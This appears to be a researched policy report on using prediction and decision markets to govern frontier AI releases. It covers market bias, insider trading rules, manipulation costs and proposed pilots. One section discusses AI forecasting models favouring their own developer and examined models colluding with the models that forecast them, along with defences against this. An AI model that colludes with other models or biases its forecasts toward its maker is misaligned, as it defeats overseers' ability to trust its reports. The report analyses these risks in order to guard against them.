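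Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds unexpectedly fell around the 30 model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier. In a simple model, the average fall could mean that investors expected annual growth to be 0.05 percentage points lower, or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, was 0.1 percentage points less likely each year. It could also mean that AI gains were going to wealthy people who save more, or that investors thought the government's finances had improved. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

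One developer's choice has little effect on national interest rates, so finding even a clear signal would take many releases. Bond yields are therefore more useful for tracking investors' expectations of AI in general than for deciding whether to pause a particular training run.

#### A later panel

A contract could also settle before any disaster, based on a panel's estimate of the risk. Suppose the panel reports six months after the decision and puts the chance of disaster at x. A contract that pays 110 × (1 − x) after release would trade at 93.5 if traders expected the panel to say 15%. If they expected 5%, the price would be 104.5 and the market would favour release.

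This repair works because panel members, unlike traders, can take into account outcomes in which they would be dead. It assumes that the disaster won't happen before they report, that they will know more by then than the developer knows now, and that they will be honest about a decision already made. If they can estimate the risk well, the developer might do better to ask them before releasing the model.

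Replacing the panel with a later market would bring the problem back. To reduce selection bias, Astral Codex Ten suggests having early traders forecast what a conditional market's price will be just before the decision. But in the catastrophe example, the later price would still be 110, so an accurate forecast would also be 110.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists similar ways of scoring long-range forecasts early, such as interim indicators and comparisons with other forecasters. It sensibly recommends labelling the results as provisional, but a binding market would have to use them anyway.

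### Long waits and rare events

The benefits of safety research or a pause may take years to appear, and few people want to tie up money that long. Among the Polymarket and Kalshi questions that Asterisk considered potentially useful, those that settled within 90 days drew most of the trading.

Fradkin and colleagues say that long contracts must pay at least the risk-free rate to make up for the interest traders lose by waiting, and they suggest that AI companies sponsor the markets. Even then, a trader who buys a contract that is 10% too cheap and settles in ten years earns only about one extra percentage point a year, which is a small reward for so much uncertainty.

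Rare events cause a different problem, because traders who underestimate the risk seldom lose money. They profit until the disaster happens, while traders who overestimate the risk lose money steadily. If the true risk is 1% a year, a trader who treats it as zero will make money in about nine decades out of ten.

Nobody else can easily check the prices either. If every major release carried a 3% chance of disaster, there would be a 5% chance of getting through 99 releases without one. At the pace Andrews and Farboodi recorded, 99 releases would take about ten years, and by then the models would have little in common with the early ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are not good enough to guide governments. Betting real money on such forecasts would not increase the number of disasters available to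 test them.

Abaluck proposes testing forecasters on more frequent events, including release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. This would expose people who are bad at forecasting AI in general, but it can't show that someone who predicts benchmark scores well is also good at predicting catastrophes.

### Existing conditional forecasts on AI policy

There seems to be no real-money market on what would happen if a developer paused or released a particular model. Asterisk counted a few dozen real-money markets on AI, with about $25 million of trading, on questions such as which company would have the best model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version of that market pays out according to the rankings on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

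Existing conditional forecasts come mainly from small groups of invited people. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a six-month pause on the largest AI projects, brought together about 20 experts and professional forecasters. Only five or six people answered the average question. For some questions, they estimated how likely a dangerous development would be with and without a particular policy. In one comparison of hardware policies, they forecast a 51% chance in one case and a 68% chance in the other that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030.

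The workshop's definition of a "moderate catastrophe" required a disaster that prompted a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. This rule is easy to check, but it partly measures what politicians choose to talk about, and it leaves out disasters that no such official comments on.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a larger exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, given various AI capabilities and safeguards. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if language models passed certain tests. A death toll is a much clearer outcome than a politician's statement, but this was a survey, so nobody could profit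 by correcting a mistaken answer.

A play-money market, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, covers only worlds where people survive, which avoids the problem that nobody can collect after extinction. It appears to have had 28 traders, who gave an effective international moratorium a 17% chance of being the main reason. The rules call for a judgement in December 2035, based as far as possible on public evidence and expert consensus. Even if the 17% is accurate, it doesn't show how much a moratorium would improve the odds of survival. That also depends on how likely a moratorium is in worlds where everyone dies, and no trader could collect on a bet about those.

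## Who could trade on AI development decisions, and who would be bound

No binding decision market on a frontier AI developer's choices is publicly known. Several related schemes have been proposed, and one AI safety start-up has used play-money markets to choose research projects.

### The case for markets

The people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that will profit from releasing it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relays an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most advanced internal models had become too powerful to release safely. A regulator could track how those fears change from week to week through a market price, but not through a news report. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests subsidising important markets for this reason. It also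 warns that the markets could leak dangerous information, or lead people to behave worse because they expect exposure.

Abaluck's proposal is the most developed. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if current plans continued. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause and a human audit. Work would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

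Many existing proposals require action only once a model has shown a dangerous ability, which may be too late. A forecast could prompt action sooner. Markets would supply some of the evidence for these forecasts. The forecasting models would use public prices, and developers could give employees money that they had to use in an internal market. However, Abaluck concedes that such forecasts can show that action is needed without showing which action would work. A decision market would compare the options directly, but selection bias could distort its prices.

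Fradkin and Karger, in *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, ask for $250,000 to spend four months designing markets on AI capabilities, adoption and jobs. They estimate that the full scheme would cost about $10 million, and they had raised no money when they made the request. These markets would forecast AI's effects but would not be used to make decisions. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) proposes that developers buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government, which involves no betting despite the name.

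### A trial on research projects

The closest thing to a trial is Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025). Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, used markets on Manifold to choose three of nine projects for a research training programme in Cambridge. Traders forecast five outcomes for each project: a popular post on LessWrong, a post that reached a higher level of popularity, a paper within nine months, acceptance at a leading conference and at least ten citations. Geodesic averaged each project's probabilities and chose the project with the highest average in each of three groups.

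Bolton Bailey, who had run the coin experiment, found a flaw in the averaging. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and a finished paper would have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to be accepted and to get ten citations. B wins because it averages 73% on these three measures, while A averages 60%. Yet A is twice as likely to end with an accepted paper, at 40% to B's 20%. Geodesic confirmed that B would win but thought such a case unlikely.

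The deadlines for posts and papers passed in June and September 2026, but no results appear to have been published. Even good results would be hard to interpret, because there is no comparable group of projects chosen by the mentors alone.

### What insiders know and whether they may trade

Outsiders can't judge whether a release is safe without knowing the developer's test results, security and plans. Either the developer publishes this information or people who already have it must trade.

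Some insiders may already be betting on AI releases. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made more than $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. But a trader who knows when a company will release a model doesn't necessarily know whether releasing it is a good decision.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked at long-shot bets of at least $2,500, on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. About 14% of them won overall, compared with 52% in markets on military and defence matters. The group thinks insider trading is most likely where a few people decide on behalf of an institution. AI companies make release decisions this way too. The group acknowledges that long shots can also win more often than their prices imply because the public's expectations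 were mistaken.

In the military markets, winning long-shot bets were especially common in the last 12 hours before closing. If insiders traded that late on an AI release, prices from those hours would make up only a quarter of a 48-hour average.

#### Event contracts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US exchanges such as Kalshi. On 4 December 2026 it approved a rule for contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful acts. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a contract falls into one of these categories only if the activity determines its payout, and the CFTC must then review it rather than ban it automatically. A contract on a model's release date would normally fall outside the rule. Abaluck's example, a contract on an AI-assisted biological incident, could fall within it if the incident were an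 attack.

The CFTC argues that federal anti-fraud law covers event contracts because they are swaps, a type of derivative, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*. The agency relies mainly on Rule 180.1, which it modelled on the securities rule against fraud. The lawyer de Silva (2026) challenges that use of the rule in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*.

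Prosecutors are nevertheless bringing cases. In April they charged a soldier who allegedly made more than $400,000 from bets on a US operation to capture Venezuela's president, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026). The Google engineer's case followed in May. It concerned search trends rather than earnings or mergers, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Prosecutors could plausibly treat trades on confidential safety-test results the same way.

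The CFTC's February advisory concerns the misappropriation of confidential information (Katten, *Trading on Tomorrow*, 2026). If a developer invited its staff to trade, they might not be misappropriating anything, but an exchange could still exclude them. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reproduces terms that bar anyone with material non-public information from trading, and Kalshi now checks the employment of traders in sensitive markets (The Block, *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*). From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should deter illegal trading, but it will also keep some private knowledge out of prices.

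#### Shares

An employer's permission would help less in a market on the developer's own share price. Insiders owe a duty to shareholders, so they must disclose material information or refrain from trading. Swaps tied to a single company's shares generally fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission instead of the CFTC.

A developer could publish everything traders need, but detailed test results might help attackers and competitors. A market closed to outsiders avoids that risk. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that Google and Anthropic have both built internal play-money markets on matters such as project deadlines. Employees could forecast safety results in the same way, but managers could ignore the prices or shut the market down unless an outside body had a right to see the prices.

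### More money, and more to gain

A large listed developer could put far more money behind a decision than a DAO could, and people would have far more to gain from the result.

MetaDAO's pool could supply about $1 million for a decision, roughly 1% of MetaDAO's market value. The table compares this with a developer worth $1 trillion that commits 0.1% or 1% of its value. The gains in the table are the $1.57 million that an attacker tried to take from Umbra and the $5 billion release from the earlier liability example.

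| | DAO | Developer committing 0.1% | Developer committing 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money behind the decision | $1 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Money needed to raise the pass price by 3% if nobody sells | $7,440 | $7.4 million | $74 million |
| Gain from a favourable decision | $1.57 million | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain per dollar needed | About $210 | About $670 | About $67 |

The developer's market is a thousand to ten thousand times larger, but a manipulator's potential gain is larger by roughly the same factor, so size alone offers no clear protection. An executive who owned 1% of the company would gain $50 million from the release. With 1% of the company's value in the pool, the executive would lose only about $1.1 million by overpaying for pass shares. This comparison somewhat understates the developer's protection, because professional traders would be much quicker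 to sell against a false rise in a famous company's shares than in a small token.

Share price leaves out most harm to other people, but markets on other outcomes would have much less money. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had drawn only $319,365, although its bettors thought Anthropic would probably be worth more than $1.5 trillion.

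Subsidies could attract more traders. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, suggests subsidies averaging about a third of the value that proposals add. For a decision worth $5 billion, that would be about $1.7 billion, or 170 times the estimated cost of Fradkin and Karger's whole scheme.

### When AI systems do the trading

AI could do much of the research. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

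Cheap forecasts could make small markets much more useful. If researching a decision costs $1,000, a pool needs about $9 million, half in dollars and half in tokens, for a trader to recover that cost by correcting a 3% error. If the research costs $10, the pool needs only about $90,000.

Models that forecast well can still trade badly, though. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an earlier test in which six frontier models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost money on Kalshi, from 16% to almost 31%, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. Newer models may do better, but they would also need the developer's private information to improve much on public forecasts.

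#### Models judging their own maker

Suppose thousands of copies of a developer's model trade on whether its successor is safe. They may look like a crowd, but they would tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, even a million copies are worth only 1.25 independent forecasters. Other traders might also mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

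The developer could cheaply manipulate such a market by training or instructing its model to be more optimistic about the developer's products, instead of buying pass shares. It might do this by accident, for example by training the model on the developer's view of its own safety work. Identity checks would show who owned a trading account but not whose model had chosen the trades.

Abaluck worries that the models under examination could collude with the models doing the forecasting. The proposed defences are to use forecasting models from several makers, keep developers from knowing which ones, and run them in secure facilities that release only probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a rival's model might exaggerate the danger to favour its own maker.

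Regulators could test for such favouritism by asking every model the same questions about every developer. If OpenAI's model rated OpenAI's releases as safer than other models did, but agreed with them about everyone else's, that would suggest bias. The model might also be better at predicting how closely related models behave, so regulators would need to compare the forecasts with later audit findings.

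### Drawing lots without releasing dangerous models

A board or government is unlikely to let a random draw release a model it considers dangerous, even to remove selection bias. Hanson's one-way version, which would randomly block perhaps 5% of approved releases, would be safer. But if a blocked release cost the developer $5 billion, the average cost would be $250 million per approved release. Geodesic declined to randomise even its choice of research projects. It thought serious bias was unlikely because the options were similar and the mentors were themselves trading.

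*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that randomisation either makes the market an ineffective way to decide or fails to cure the bias. That is too pessimistic about small, reversible decisions, where an organisation can tolerate some bad choices made at random, but the objection is hard to answer for a dangerous release.

A better option is to choose inspections at random. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes 16 real-money markets on how one person would rate films, only five of which were settled against that person's ratings. This approach is meant to approximate an expensive expert's judgement on many cases by having the expert examine a small random sample. An AI developer could likewise have traders forecast what an independent auditor would conclude about each model update, then have the auditor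 examine a random sample, so that nobody would have to release anything dangerous to settle the bets.

### Who decides now

At present, a developer's executives and board decide whether to release a model. They can question staff, order another test and consider harms that no contract measures. But they also have an interest in the company's success, and outsiders usually can't see the evidence they used.

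Published safety frameworks limit that discretion by stating which dangers require which safeguards. The companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can also weaken them. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports criticism of Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

State laws add some outside scrutiny. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements.

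| State law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

These requirements make a developer's conduct easier to check but largely leave the release decision to the developer. New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.02% of the gain in the $5 billion example. A market could give outsiders a financial reason to look for mistakes, and incident reports and audits could be used to settle the bets. But traders, unlike auditors, can't demand to see documents.

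A market adopted by one company would not bind its competitors, and the company's board might be able to abandon the market unless the charter or an outside contract prevented this. OpenAI argues that no single lab, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should make the rules. By that standard, giving the decision to whoever has money to trade would be no improvement. Binding every developer would require legislation, and legislators would have to decide who could trade.

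### Three possible roles

Market prices could be published as advice, trigger a human review or determine a binding decision. The existing evidence supports some of these roles much better than others. The table gives a possible pilot for each.

| Role | Cases | Metric | Comparison group | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | Results of planned safety tests | Mean squared error | Forecasts of the same results by the developer's risk staff | Stop after 350 results, or immediately if the market leaks dangerous information |
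| Trigger for review | Minor model updates | Share of audits that find a serious fault | Randomly chosen updates that the market did not flag | Stop after 62 audits in each group, or immediately if an unflagged update causes serious harm |
| Binding decision | Small safety research grants | Quality ratings by judges who don't know how each project was chosen | Grants chosen by a committee | Stop after 63 grants in each group, or after applicants' trades decide two awards |

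#### Published advice

The evidence best supports using markets for advice, since markets at Google, Ford and Koch forecast more accurately than the companies' own experts. Some donors already use AI forecasts this way. FutureSearch (2026) estimates what AI safety organisations would achieve at different levels of funding. One question in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* is whether a frontier developer or government institute will document its use of tools from Transluce, an AI safety organisation, in an official model evaluation.

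The figure of 350 results comes from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculation of how many forecasts it takes to detect an improvement of 0.02 in mean squared error. The developer would probably need at least that many, because tests of the same model are likely to succeed or fail together. The developer should keep the market only if its forecasts improve on the staff's by at least 0.02.

Accurate forecasts can improve decisions only if managers use them. To test their effect, the developer could randomly hide half of the forecasts from managers until after each decision, then check whether managers chose differently when they saw the forecasts and whether independent reviewers judged those choices to be better.

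#### A trigger for human review

Some evidence supports using a market as an alarm. Traders stopped the attempt to take Umbra's treasury, and small pools can reward people for catching large mistakes. A false alarm would lead to an audit and a delay, whereas in a binding market a wrong price could decide whether a model is released.

This role also fixes a weakness in MetaDAO's design, which cancels the pass trades of traders who stop a bad proposal. In an audit market, traders who warn of a fault help trigger the audit and get paid if it proves them right. If the audit takes place before release, they can also collect before any disaster happens. A competitor could buy contracts to delay a rival's release, but would lose money if the audit found nothing.

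In the pilot, auditors would examine every update the market flagged and an equal number of others, without knowing which were which. If they found serious faults in 30% of flagged updates and 10% of the others, 62 audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pilot would have to use minor updates, because the whole industry makes about ten major releases a year, and auditing 124 of them would take more than 12 years.

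#### A binding decision

Nothing in the record justifies letting market prices determine whether a lab releases a frontier model or continues a dangerous training run. MetaDAO's clearest successes involved obvious theft or comparing a token's price with the cash backing it, and no available payout measure handles catastrophe well. Binding markets are more reasonable for research grants that a committee has already judged safe, since a poor choice would mostly waste money.

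A funder could randomly split a list of acceptable proposals in two, then let a market choose from one half and a committee from the other. With 63 grants in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the projects' ratings. At $50,000 each, the grants would total $6.3 million. A developer could run a similar test with a small share of its computing time instead of money.
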